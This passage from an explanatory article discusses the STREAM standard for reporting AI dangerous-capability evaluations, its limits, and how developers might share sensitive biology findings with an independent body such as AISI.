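| Part | Examples of what to report |
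|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which capability the test concerns, and what score would rule it in or out |
| Test and grading | Number and type of questions, who or what graded them, how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, which safeguards were on, how testers got the best performance |
| Model's results | Average or best scores, margins of error, number of runs |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how they performed, or why there were none |
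| Interpretation | What evidence would have changed the conclusion, how long staff had to study the results, who disagreed |

STREAM's questions about interpretation are probably the most useful for judging a release. Without them, a company that gave its staff two days to study the results, or overruled half of the staff, could publish the same confident paragraph as one whose staff took a month and reached agreement. But STREAM rates the reporting, not the tests themselves, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. The first version also concentrates on automated question sets and gives only preliminary advice on trials with people.

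Some of this information is dangerous to publish. To judge whether a model is near CB-2, a reader would want to know which steps of making a weapon it helps with most and where its advice still fails, but an attacker would want the same details. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave out the sensitive details, give them to an independent body such as AISI, and publish a statement from that body alongside the results.

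This would have been useful in the five biology cases. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions because exposing scientists who may be innocent could put them at risk. But Koblentz told Gounder that to recognise a weapons programme, he would look at the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and the source of the money. Anthropic says it shared findings with the authorities in at least one case, but the public has no independent statement of how they assessed those findings.
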